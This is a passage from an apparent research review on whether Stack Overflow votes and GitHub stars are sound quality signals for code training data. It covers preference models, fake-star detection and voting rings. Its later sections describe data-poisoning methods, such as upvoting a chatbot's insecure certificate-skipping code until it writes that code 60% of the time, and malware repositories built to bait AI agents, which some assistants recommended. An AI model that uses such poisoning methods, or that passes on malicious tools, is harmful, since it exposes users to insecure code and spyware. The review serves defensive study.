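When only 7,000 comparisons are available, training on votes first adds more than 8 points on both tests, but with 800,000 it adds only 0.1 and 1.3 points. Votes are therefore most useful to developers who have few comparisons, and a laboratory with a large collection might gain almost nothing.

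The results from the team's own pipeline suggest the opposite, however. When they used the preference models to train a chatbot on their in-house data, starting from votes raised its score on an in-house coding evaluation from 56.6 to 64.5. They don't say how large the in-house dataset was. The evaluation followed the method of Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, so the gain may partly reflect how the code was presented.

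Votes may also be losing their role as a sign of correctness. Wang and colleagues note that developers can now use fixed rules to reward a model for its code, such as whether it passes tests. Tests are a much better check of whether a program works than any number of votes, but they still wouldn't catch the insecure line in the certificate example.

### Longer answers first

Early in training, the model mostly learned to prefer long answers. On Stack Exchange pairs it hadn't trained on, it agreed with voters 82% of the time when they chose the longer answer and 57% of the time when they chose the shorter one. Voters also tend to favour longer answers, but the model exaggerated this tendency.

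The bias toward longer answers shrank with more training data. Accuracy stayed about the same when the preferred answer was the longer one, and kept rising slowly when it was the shorter one. Larger models also relied less on length. When WorldPM picked the best of 256 chatbot answers, the answers it picked got shorter as its training went on.

Askell and colleagues were right to suspect that models trained on votes rely on features like length. Enough data can correct much of the problem, because many pairs of answers contradict simple rules based on those features. A bias toward insecure shortcuts would fade in the same way only if the secure answer won often enough, in threads where the model could identify the reason.

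### Safety tests that leave out insecure code

Wang and colleagues used seven benchmarks with 20 parts, some of them labeled as safety tests. Those parts test whether the model prefers a refusal when someone asks for something harmful, and whether it tolerates harmless questions that sound dangerous. They don't cover a question about a certificate error, which is neither harmful nor dangerous-sounding. The coding tests check only whether programs give the right result, and none of the benchmarks measures whether the code is secure.

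WorldPM is therefore good evidence that votes can help a large model recognise correct code, but it doesn't show whether the model's ratings favour secure code, insecure code or neither. Tests that use votes as the answer key have the same gap. *HumanRankEval* (Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2024) scores a language model by how closely the probabilities it gives to forum answers follow their votes, so a model would lose marks for favouring the careful certificate answer over the popular one.

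### When upvotes were not enough

A smaller experiment at Microsoft Research gave votes a much worse report. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, took 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and trained a model of about 220 million parameters to score the answers. Unlike the Qwen team, they made the size of a win count:

```text
loss = max( 0, m − (f(better) − f(worse)) )
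m = log10( votes of better / votes of worse )
```

Here *f* is the model's score for an answer. The loss is zero once the higher-voted answer scores at least the margin *m* above the other. The margin is 1 point when one answer has ten times the votes of the other, and 0.3 when it has twice the votes. In the certificate example, `verify=False` would have to score 0.45 higher.

The model trained only on upvotes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that drew on relevant evidence, and higher scores to answers that people had written for a different, related question. In one test, it had to rank a question's top-voted answer above about 40 off-topic ones, and it scored 0.31. Always ranking that answer first would score 1, and always ranking it third would score 0.33.

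The cause is a lack of certain examples in forum data. People on Stack Exchange seldom post irrelevant answers, so a model trained only on voted answers never learns that relevance matters. The training data also included no answers written by chatbots, which is a serious gap because developers use preference models mainly to rate chatbot answers.

To fix this, the team built additional pairs in which one answer was better for a known reason. Each kind of pair taught one principle, or axiom. They then checked the models against human judges, who had compared chatbots' answers to difficult research questions:

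| Training data | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to related questions, as bad examples | 34.2% |
| Plus chatbot answers with and without evidence | 56.5% |
| Plus answers with planted errors or irrelevant evidence | 65.9% |
| Plus combinations of the two top-voted answers | 66.8% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the model trained only on votes did worse than chance on this test. It tended to rank answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, at the top and those from GPT-4 near the bottom. The off-topic examples raised its score at finding the top-voted answer from 0.31 to 0.64 but didn't help it judge chatbots. Agreement passed 50% only after the team added chatbot-written answers. With all the pairs, the small model agreed with the judges slightly more often than GPT-4 did (66.8% against 65.4%).

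The votes carried some information about quality. Before training, the team asked paid annotators to compare the top-voted answer with the worst one for 134 questions, and the annotators preferred the top-voted answer 79% of the time. This figure may be too low. When the same kind of annotators compared a top-voted answer with an answer to a different question, they chose the relevant one only 74% of the time, so they must have found some of the material hard to judge.

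The annotators had particular trouble with planted errors. Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite good answers to include false but believable claims. The annotators preferred the top-voted human answer to such a rewrite 61% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 87% of the time. These were general questions, and programmers might do better on code. Still, people seem to miss mistakes easily when the writing is fluent.

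WorldPM may have succeeded with votes alone partly because its models were at least six times larger and saw more data. Wang and colleagues suggest that failures of this kind come from too little training. On tests with off-topic or subtly wrong answers, their models of every size improved steadily as the number of pairs grew. But size isn't the whole explanation. Rosset and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model from StackLLaMA, another project that used Stack Exchange data, and it scored only 0.27 on finding the top-voted answer. The two teams also used different tests, and picking one answer out of more than 40 is much harder than choosing between two.

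None of the added principles concerned security. The method could include one, since it only requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, such as a secure and an insecure version of the same code.

### Fewer stars, better code?

The evidence on stars comes from a different kind of training, in which the model learns to continue code. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) compared filters for the project that later produced StarCoder 2. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files from GitHub, applying one additional filter at a time. The star filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. The team expected this filter to help because earlier projects had used stars as a sign of quality.

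The table gives results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each figure is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts would pass hidden tests.

| Filter | Data kept | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional filter | 100% | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| At least 5 stars | 31% | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Reasonable share of comments | 80% | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| Stricter removal of near-copies | 80% | 38 | 37 | 37 |
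| Removal of text that looks unlike normal code | 95% | 35 | 35 | 36 |

The star filter was the only one that made the model clearly worse. It lowered the model's score in all 18 comparisons, which covered two sets of problems (the second was MBPP), three languages, and counts of one, ten and 100 attempts. On a task that involved filling in a missing line, the model's accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points.

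The exception was writing short descriptions of Python functions, where the model trained with the star filter did slightly better than the unfiltered one. The team attributes this to the larger share of Python in the starred files, 32% against 28%. Starred projects may also have better documentation.

Filtering by stars might have hurt the models because it left less data, even if the starred files were a little better than the rest. The filter removed 69% of the data, far more than any other filter. The models seem to have trained for equally long. If so, each starred file came up about three times as often as a file in the full set, and a model learns less from seeing a file again than from seeing a new one.

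Ben Allal and colleagues raise this objection and partly answer it. The model with the star filter fell behind early in training, before repetition could have mattered much, so they conclude that data quality also contributed. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on one training run per filter, and two runs can differ by chance. The team could have separated the effects of volume and quality by training another model on a random 31% of the files. If that model had also done badly, volume would be the cause, but if it had beaten the model with the star filter, the starred files would be worse material for these tests.

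The result is limited to HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short, self-contained functions. Student exercises and personal projects probably contain many such functions, but few people star those projects. Most code in a popular web framework makes sense only alongside the framework's other files. So even if stars are a fair sign of good engineering, filtering by them could select the wrong training code for these tests.

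Even a threshold of one star would have removed more than 40% of the files, because they came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold from five to ten would have removed only another 5%. The YuLan team required more than 100 stars, so it must have lost much more data, and it had no comparison to show whether that was worthwhile. StarCoder 2 later used stars only to choose between near-copies, which avoids the loss of volume.

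### Does one measure of quality fit every task?

More recent work suggests that the trouble goes beyond stars. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, measured how much individual files help a model. They trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on code, then gave it one more training step on a single file and checked whether it had improved:

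```text
influence = loss on test problems before the step − loss after the step
```

A positive value means the file helped. The team calculated this value for 20,000 files in ten languages and seven sets of programming problems, then continued the training with either the more helpful or the less helpful half. The more helpful half gave better results on most of the tasks.

A file that helped with one task often did not help with another. A file's influence was similar across the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval, which contain the same problems. But files that helped with HumanEval tended to hurt on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.38. Influence also changed during training. Its values after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with those after 100 billion.

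The team then looked at two popular filters. One uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The other asks a chatbot, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate how educational a file is from 1 to 5. Neither picked out the most helpful files, and average influence fell slightly as the educational rating rose from 1 to 4. A small model that the team trained to predict influence did little better, and the files it chose were no more useful than random ones.

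Xing and colleagues judged the two filters by whether they agreed with the influence scores, and didn't train models on the files each filter would keep. A filter could improve a whole dataset in ways that single training steps don't reveal. They also calculated influence on problems from the same benchmarks they used for the final tests, including every HumanEval problem, which makes the selected files look more useful than they might be elsewhere.

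The study didn't include stars or votes. But if it is right about how much usefulness varies, stars look even less promising as a filter, because a star count is the same for every file in a repository and for every purpose. For example, a file that helps a model solve short puzzles might have no effect on how securely it writes code, or might make its code less secure. Researchers could measure this with the same method by calculating the loss on a set of secure solutions.

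### From a filter to the security of the output

None of these four training studies varied a minimum score or star count and then measured the security of the code the model wrote. The Wang and Rosset studies tested ratings of answers, and the Ben Allal and Xing studies tested whether programs worked, but neither kind of test can substitute for measuring security.

A fair test would repeat the SantaCoder experiment with the control it lacked. Researchers would train several models on datasets of equal size, some filtered by votes or stars and one chosen at random. They would then have each model write security-sensitive code, such as a connection to a server, and check separately whether the code works and whether it is safe. They would also need to report results separately for each topic, because a filter may change the mix of topics.

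The effect of some filters would be very hard to detect. In the sample by Chen and colleagues, keeping only accepted answers lowered the insecure share from 45.1% to 44.6%. If a model writes insecure code about as often as it appears in the training data, researchers would need about 155,000 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that half-point difference at the 5% significance level. Filtering by the author's reputation lowered the share from 45.1% to 34.1%, and about 300 programs from each model would be enough to detect that difference. These figures ignore chance differences between training runs, which could easily exceed half a point.

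Preference models would take less work to test, because they only have to rate code that already exists. A researcher could collect pairs of working answers to the same question, one secure and one not, and count how often the model rates the secure answer higher. The two answers in each pair would have to be similar in length, because careful answers often need more explanation and a model could prefer them just for being longer.

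## Measured manipulation of votes, reputation and stars

Some of the votes and stars that the audits and training experiments treated as genuine were given dishonestly, and researchers have tried to measure how many. Stars are easier to study than votes because anyone can see who gave them. Stack Overflow shows outsiders a post's score but not who voted on it.

### Fake stars on GitHub

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars. It defines a star as fake if somebody bought it, traded it for another star or gave it in return for a gift. The paper's detection program, StarScout, flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories.

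Not all of these repositories had cheated. Accounts that deliver paid stars also star well-known projects whose owners never asked for them. The team therefore kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, making up more than half of that month's total, and whose suspected stars exceeded 10% of all their stars. That left 18,617 repositories with what the team calls fake star campaigns, about 301,000 accounts, and 3.81 million stars. (The paper's introduction puts the 6.0 million next to the 18,617, but the first number comes from before this step and the second from after it.)

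The 3.81 million are about 1.2% of all stars in the period. He and colleagues put the share at 1% or less in every month, which is inconsistent with a total of 1.2%, but both figures are small. The share of affected repositories is much larger. In July 2024, the worst month, 3,499 repositories had run a campaign, one in six of those that gained at least 50 stars. The overall percentage is low because a few famous projects collect a huge number of genuine stars, but a star filter counts a repository that barely passes the threshold the same as a famous one.

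Campaigns were rare before 2022 and surged in 2024. The YuLan team took its star counts in March 2023, so the surge had little effect on its data. A team applying the same rule in mid-2024 would have encountered many more promoted repositories.

### Accounts that star once and accounts that star together

StarScout searches for two patterns. One, the low-activity signature, is an account that has starred one repository and taken at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Some sellers apparently register accounts for a single job and then abandon them. An ordinary person may also sign up, star a friend's project and never return, so the team ignored these stars unless a repository had at least 50 of them.

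The lockstep signature is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. Here is a small invented example, with the date of each star:

| | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 March | 10 May | – |
| Account B | 5 March | – | 2 August |
| Account C | – | 14 May | 6 August |

Each column looks harmless by itself, since two people can easily discover the same project in the same week. But the same three accounts keep turning up, and that is much harder to explain by chance. No account has to star every repository. The definition only requires the following:

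```text
a group of at least n accounts and at least m repositories, where
each repository has stars from at least ρ·n of these accounts
within some period of length Δt
```

The example fits this with *n* and *m* equal to 3, ρ equal to 2/3, and a period of 30 days. In their search, He and colleagues required at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and set ρ to 1/2. Each repository therefore needed stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days, but the 30 days could start at a different time for each repository. This signature accounts for 4.93 million of the 6.0 million suspected stars.

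Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories, then repeatedly adjusts the time periods and the group's membership to make the group as large as possible. It is fast but can miss groups.

Lockstep detection can also flag innocent activity. A lecturer who asked 50 students to star ten course projects over a term would probably create a lockstep signature.

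### How far to trust the counts

To measure how much StarScout misses, the team tested it on a malware campaign that other security researchers had documented. The campaign involved 847 repositories, each with more than 50 stars, and 15,672 suspicious accounts. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81%) and 11,903 of the accounts (76%). This is a good result for a large and rather crude campaign, but StarScout may do worse where sellers pay real people to give stars.

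False alarms are harder to measure because nobody outside the trade knows which stars were bought. The team didn't want to buy any as a test, since that would have funded the sellers. Instead, they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025:

| | Ordinary comparison group | Everything StarScout flagged | Campaigns only |
|---|---|---|---|
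| Repositories gone | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts gone | 4% | 19% | 57% |

GitHub removes repositories for malware and copyright violations as well as for fraud, so a deletion doesn't prove that the stars were fake. Still, a deletion rate of 90% against 5% makes it very likely that most of the campaign repositories were involved in some kind of abuse. The evidence is weaker for individual accounts, and weakest for the low-activity signature without the extra filtering, where only 14% of repositories had disappeared.

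He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories, it would still wrongly flag around 180. They consider its evidence insufficient for punishing anyone and recommend that GitHub check it against private information such as IP addresses. A dataset builder can be less careful, because wrongly dropping 180 repositories from a training set does little harm compared with what a public accusation of fraud could do to their owners.

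### What people used the stars for

Most of the promoted repositories seem to have been bait for malware. The team couldn't read the deleted ones, but many had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Similar repositories that were still online tricked visitors into downloading harmful files. About 84% of the campaign repositories were active for less than ten days.

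The 1,783 surviving repositories matter more for training data because a later collection can still include them. The team examined all 78 campaign repositories that had reached GitHub Trending, a page of projects currently attracting attention, and all 229 linked to published software packages. In a random sample of 299 others, 31% were spam or malware, 20% tutorials and demonstrations, 15% AI projects, 13% tools and applications, and 10% blockchain projects. Some of the AI repositories accompanied academic papers or belonged to start-ups. Earlier reports suggest that the owners of such projects might want stars because investors and employers look at them.

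The tutorials and AI projects contain ordinary code, and a pipeline that filters by stars would treat them as popular. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone bought stars to influence what a language model learns.

Few of the promoted projects gained real users. Of the 738 packages linked to campaign repositories, 70% had no dependent packages in the same catalogue. Socket, a security company that worked on the study, added the detector to its product, which raised alerts for 283 of about two million lists of components in its customers' software.

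### Fifty stars against the thresholds

Sellers usually offer stars in lots of 50 or 100. Most of the star filters that researchers have described require fewer than that:

| Filter | Stars required | Reached with one lot of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder experiment | At least 5 | Yes |
| Code review model (Tufano and colleagues) | At least 10, plus 10 contributors and 50 pull requests | Stars yes, the rest no |
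| BOXBOX benchmark (Tan and colleagues) | 10 to 4,999 | Yes |
| YuLan | More than 100 | No |

Even the YuLan threshold offers limited protection, since the campaign repositories had on average about 205 suspected fake stars each. A few extreme cases may have raised that average, but three quarters of the packages belonged to repositories with at least 240 stars in total.

A handful of friends could also push a repository over the thresholds of 5 and 10 stars without a seller. He and colleagues didn't count repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so their study can't show how often this happens.

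Combining stars with other signs of activity probably helps. Accounts in the campaigns mostly gave stars and seldom opened pull requests or discussed problems, which take more effort to fake. Forks are less useful as a second check, because about 7% of the accounts split their activity between starring and forking, and the team suspects that some sellers offer both.

### Do fake stars attract real ones?

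Earlier experiments found that a planted upvote brings more upvotes, so a bought star might bring real ones. To test this, He and colleagues followed repositories from month to month. They estimated how many real stars a repository gained in a month depending on the real and fake stars it had gained before, adjusting for lasting differences between repositories.

In their model, doubling the fake stars a repository gained in one month would increase its new real stars by about 5% the next month and 2% the month after. Doubling the real stars instead would bring about 29% more the next month. After two months, the effect of fake stars turned slightly negative, and doubling the older fake stars was associated with about 3% fewer new real stars. The team concluded that buying stars promotes a project for less than two months and then becomes a liability.

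The numbers don't prove cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project. The short-term gain may also be smaller than it appears, because the team counted as real every star that StarScout hadn't flagged, and StarScout missed about a quarter of the accounts in the known campaign. If a seller delivers an order over several weeks, some of the later stars counted as real may come from the same order as the earlier fake ones.

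This result is discouraging for a start-up hoping for attention, but it matters less for training data. A star filter counts fake stars too, so a repository can pass the threshold without drawing anyone to look at it.

### Voting rings on Stack Overflow

Because votes on Stack Overflow are secret, Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, began with what users had reported. In March 2018 they searched two discussion sites about the platform for the phrase "voting ring" and read 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. Only 74 described a way of cheating, and the team sorted these into six types:

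- **Voting rings:** friends, or several accounts of one person, upvote each other's posts.
- **Bounty gaming:** an asker gives a bounty to a friend, or offers one to attract upvotes to the question.
- **Revenge voting:** a user downvotes many posts by someone they are angry with.
- **Badge hunting:** a group votes a question down and its answer up to earn a badge for good answers to bad questions.
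- **Edit gaming:** a user makes trivial edits to other people's posts for 2 points each.
- **Closing rings:** a group tries to get someone's questions closed.

The abstract of the journal version, *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2024), reports four types of reputation gaming. Voting rings were the most common scheme in the 2021 version, and the team called them the most prevalent on the site. That ranking is unsurprising because the team had searched for "voting ring".

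One report describes students from a single university who created dozens of accounts, posted poor questions, answered them with mostly plagiarised text and upvoted the results. In another case, a moderator accused a ring of "propping up low-quality or incorrect content". In most of these cases, the people involved seem to have wanted reputation. None of them appear to have cared whether the code was secure, but the posts still received their votes.

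A ring with only a few members can change a label. Suppose one member asks a question, a second answers it, and the asker and a third member upvote the answer. With two upvotes and the accepted mark, the answer gets a grade of 3 under the formula that Askell and colleagues used at Anthropic. An honest answer without the mark would need a score of at least 5 to get the same grade.

Revenge votes can matter just as much on quiet posts. One user complained that a few downvotes had pushed well-written questions from scores of 0 or 1 to −1 or 0. On the news site where Muchnik and colleagues planted votes, other readers corrected unfair downvotes, but a quiet post has few readers to do so.

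### Looking for rings without seeing the votes

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then wrote two programs to find likely cheats from public data. The first looked for small groups of users who answered each other's questions but exchanged no answers with anyone outside the group. Its best version required at least eight answers within the group, each posted less than 24 hours after the question. In a copy of the site from September 2018, it found 37 groups with 111 members in total.

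To check these results, the team looked up which of the 111 members had ever lost points because Stack Overflow cancelled votes, and found that 73% had. In 30 of the 37 groups, at least one member had lost points, and in 20 groups every member had.

The second program flagged users whose reputation had grown unusually fast between two copies of the site. In a sample of users whose growth was more than 66 times the average, 86% had lost points. This may mostly reflect how many votes these users had, because Stack Overflow also takes back points when a voter's account is deleted, which can happen at the voter's own request. The confirmed users had an average reputation of about 19,000, which corresponds to roughly 1,900 upvotes. If one vote in a thousand came from an account that no longer exists, about 85% of honest users with that many votes would also have lost points.

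The result for small groups is more convincing because their members had fewer votes and an odd pattern of behaviour. But 111 people is very few for a site with millions of users, and the program could only find rings that kept to themselves, so this isn't an estimate of how common rings are.

The figures are also old. One post in the study describes newcomers who accepted each other's answers to earn enough reputation to vote. The free votes introduced in 2025 may make that step unnecessary. These studies don't show how well the site's newer checks make up for this.

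### How Stack Overflow takes votes back

The help pages quoted in the 2021 study describe two ways of cancelling votes. A daily automatic check cancels votes when one user votes on many of another user's posts within a short time. The post author's reputation history then shows an entry called "voting corrected". Staff can also cancel votes by hand after an investigation.

When an account is deleted, its votes are normally removed too, and the users who received them see "User was removed". If the account had cast many votes, staff may keep them, since removing them could disturb many honest scores. In the study's examples, one user lost 940 points in a day because voters' accounts had been removed, and another lost 1,820 because the site corrected votes.

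Stack Overflow often reacts quickly when it reacts at all. Of the 30 groups with at least one penalised member, it took back points from 24 while they were still active and from two more within two weeks. The team saw no other group lose points for the first time during the rest of the month.

How quickly the site removes manipulated votes matters because training sets often use its quarterly copies. A copy made during a voting ring's first days may still contain votes that are corrected in later copies. Undetected votes stay in every copy. Some users kept manipulating votes after losing points, in one case through 78 separate removals.

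### Advice from new accounts

Some manipulation works through posts rather than votes. In 2024 the security company Sonatype found a harmful package called pytoileur on PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python programmers install software. The package installed spyware on Windows computers (Sonatype, *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign*). A Stack Overflow account about two days old had recommended it to people asking for help with their code, although the package was unrelated to their questions.

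The package had 264 downloads in about a day before Sonatype reported it. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024) repeats that figure, but neither source shows how many downloads came from Stack Overflow. Some were probably made by services that automatically copy or scan new packages.

Neither account mentions votes, and the posts were too new to have had much time to collect any. A minimum score would probably have kept them out of a training set. StarCoder 2's classifier might have too, since it was built to recognise answers that don't belong with their questions. The case is a fair argument for even imperfect filters, but a person or an AI tool reading the page that day could have followed the advice whatever its score.

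A manipulator could patiently build up an account's reputation first. In 2025 the public learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had run AI-written accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months. Readers took the accounts for people and gave them karma, Reddit's version of reputation. Real users cast such votes sincerely, so a search for voting rings would not flag them. However, the forum was for opinions, and an account that posts code also has to satisfy readers who can run it.

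### Malware that poses as AI tools

The campaigns investigators described in 2026 were larger than most earlier ones and reached AI assistants. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by Island, which makes a secure web browser for businesses, describes an operation called FakeGit. Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories from some 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as Skills (packaged instructions for an AI agent) or MCP servers (programs that connect an AI model to another service, such as email).

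The repositories copied or invented projects and used their front-page text, the README, to lead visitors to a harmful download. One copied the name of a collection with more than 67,000 stars. The fake had only 63 stars and 18 forks, but that would satisfy a threshold of 10. Copies also appeared in public catalogues of AI tools, where Island found more than 600 listings, some of which reproduced the README and its harmful link. Island couldn't tell whether people had submitted these listings or the catalogues had collected them automatically.

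Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. The average of about 70,000 each is strangely high for repositories with so few stars. Automated programs may account for many of the downloads, since download counts, like star counts, don't show who or what produced them.

The company then tested three AI assistants without giving them any links. When asked for a free connection to the supermarket chain Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both put the same malicious repository first. Claude Code, asked for a different tool, recommended a legitimate repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, Claude detected the suspicious contents and did not recommend the malicious repository. Island doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the results show that such mistakes happen but not how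 often.

The repository that Gemini and ChatGPT chose had only five stars, at least in Island's later list, so its stars can hardly have made it stand out. Its name closely matched the request, which seems a more likely reason for the choice.

Orchid (2026), in *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, found copying on a similar scale. Orchid searched Bing for one of their own projects and found a stranger's copy in the results. The copy included the project's full commit history and listed Orchid as a contributor. Only the README was different, and it linked to a harmful file. GitHub took about six weeks to remove that repository and another like it after Orchid reported them. The 10,000 repositories probably overlap with Island's 7,600, so adding the two figures would likely count some repositories twice.

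Most of the source code in these copies may be good, because it comes from the original project. If a copy has more stars than a little-known original, a rule that keeps the more popular of two near-identical files would choose the copy, but the model would learn from much the same code. This would be harmful only if the attacker had changed that code or if the pipeline also kept the README.

In October 2026 Island reported a malware campaign that faked more than stars. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*, a summary by Neely (2026), describes 88 repositories with working features, invented development histories and automated forks. The malware came through packages that the projects depended on. When Island asked ChatGPT, in a new, logged-out session, for the best tools to connect to the online shop platform Shopify, one of the 88 repositories was among the top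 recommendations. Google's AI summary also showed it.

Island couldn't tell which signal had led to the recommendation, or whether the attackers had been trying to influence AI systems. The stars, the invented history or a good description may have helped. Researchers could test the effect of stars without buying any, by giving an assistant saved copies of the same search results with different star counts.

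People still buy stars. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine new accounts that posted fake versions of popular AI programs within two hours on 30 November 2026. According to the site, bought stars were helping such repositories reach GitHub's lists of popular projects. Some had hundreds of stars, but no users had asked to be notified of changes.

### Retrieval and training are different routes

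The tests of AI assistants show retrieval, in which the assistant searches for information while answering a question and passes on what it finds. Claude Code, for example, searched the web, followed links through a catalogue of AI tools and opened the repositories. None of the tests shows that a model learned from a malicious repository during training.

An assistant can retrieve the repository only if it is online and easy to find when somebody asks. Removing the repository breaks the link, although copies of its README in other catalogues can keep circulating. The assistant can also inspect the files and refuse, as Claude sometimes did.

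To end up in training data, a repository has to be online when a developer collects the data, and its files have to survive the filters and the removal of near-copies. Many promoted repositories would be missed at collection because they don't stay up for long. If one does get through, deleting it from GitHub doesn't remove it from a dataset that someone has already copied, or undo what a model has learned from it.

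## Poisoning experiments: what manipulated data and feedback do to a model

A dishonestly promoted answer or repository changes a model only if several later steps also succeed. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write code that skips certificate checks. The attacker posts answers containing `verify=False` and uses several accounts to vote them up. A developer must then select those answers for a training set and train a model on them, and the model must write the same code when a programmer asks for help.

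Researchers call such attacks data poisoning. They have tested most of the links, but usually only one or two at a time. Training and reproduction are the easiest to study because a team can add bad examples to its own dataset and observe the results, so most experiments start with the bad examples already in the data.

### Getting text into a dataset

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how comments get into training data, a step that most experiments skip. It estimates that a comment left on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a large training set. Of the ordinary comments that a web archive captured, only 7.2% survived text extraction and quality filtering. Replacing them with hostile comments made no significant difference to this rate, so the filters apparently didn't screen for malicious content.

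At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting 250 comments into a training set would require posting on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Automated commenting can reach that scale, but a comment is only part of a page, so it may have less effect than a whole document written by the attacker.

A planted answer probably has a much better chance of reaching the training data on Stack Overflow. The site's quarterly copies contain every post that is still online, so the answer only has to avoid deletion and pass the developer's filter. If the filter relies on votes, promoting the answer with upvotes matters a great deal. The 0.13% estimate doesn't involve votes, so it doesn't show how much they would help.

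### Upvoting a chatbot's insecure code

The closest test of votes as an attack route used ratings of chatbot responses rather than community votes. Many chatbots let users like or dislike a response, and companies can use the clicks to train later versions. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether an ordinary user could exploit this.

The attacker in their study can write prompts and vote on the responses, but can't write the responses or access the training process. The model therefore has to produce the unwanted text before the attacker can upvote it. This was easy to achieve with suitable prompts. The main test model produced the unwanted text 68% of the time, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 did so 43% of the time.

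The main model was Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and the team cross-checked its results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ordinary preferences. Most of the experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single likes and dislikes:

```text
loss = 1 − sigmoid( f · β · (r − z) )
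r = ln( chance of this response now / chance before the training )
```

Here *f* is 1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, β is set to 0.1, and *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training lowers the loss, which starts at 0.5 because *r* and *z* are both zero. If a liked response becomes 100 times as likely and *z* stays at zero, the loss falls to 0.39. If the user had disliked that response, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.61. One click therefore determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, with no other voters to outweigh it.

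One of the attacker's goals was to make the model write the insecure line from the certificate example. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of the questions that offered both a secure and an insecure one. When it had to write the code itself, 60% of its solutions contained the weakness.

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the model systematically preferred the insecure pattern in both tests. The 53% result is weak support for that, since picking at random would give 50%. It suggests that the model lost its preference for the secure version but gained little preference for the insecure one. The 60% result is more worrying because programmers ask for code this way and because the team could check for the weakness directly in the text.

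The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short exam covering many school and university subjects, it scored about 70% in the code experiment and between 60% and 63% in the experiments with invented facts. A company that checked only such scores would not notice the manipulation. But the exam doesn't involve writing programs, so the rest of the model's code could have become worse without affecting its score.

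### Why insecure code was the easy case

The same method worked less well for teaching the model false facts. Hillel and colleagues tried it with a fictional animal and invented financial news. On two-choice questions about the animal, the share of false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the type of request. For the news, it rose from 34% to 81%. But when the model had to answer freely, it reverted to what it had learned before, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a trial with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the free answers were false.

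The researchers' explanation is that the model already knew how to write both versions of the code, so the votes only had to change which one it preferred, whereas a new fact has to displace existing knowledge. This seems plausible, and it is bad news for code security, because a model has already seen most common weaknesses thousands of times.

The training method also made a large difference. The team repeated the fictional-entity experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The model chose the false claim in 11% of the two-choice questions and made it in 5% of its free answers. That 11% is far below the 51% under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They didn't report a DPO result for insecure code, so the 60% may not apply to a company that trains on pairs.

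The team also simulated the votes, assigning likes and dislikes while building the dataset. No company collected, filtered or pooled them, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### A vote on a forum is a different thing

An attacker on Stack Overflow has a large advantage over a chatbot user, who can't write the answer. Hillel and colleagues roughly measured this advantage in an experiment that removed this limit. They put the false claims about the fictional animal directly into the training data, marked as liked. The model then chose the false claim 97% of the time, compared with 65% after the best attack by an ordinary user, and made it in 93% of its free-form answers.

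In other ways the forum is harder to manipulate, because other users can downvote or edit an answer and the site can cancel suspicious votes. A chatbot user's click is private, and nobody else votes on that response. An attacker may also need several accounts on a forum to do what one account can do in a chat.

Training also uses the two kinds of votes differently. A forum score used as a filter only determines whether the model sees an answer, while a like on a chatbot's response goes directly into the loss. Forum votes come closest to this when they are used to make preference pairs, but there the label depends on a comparison between two scores. The chatbot experiment is good evidence that a few hundred dishonest labels can change how a small model writes code, but it doesn't show how many forum votes it would take to produce those labels.

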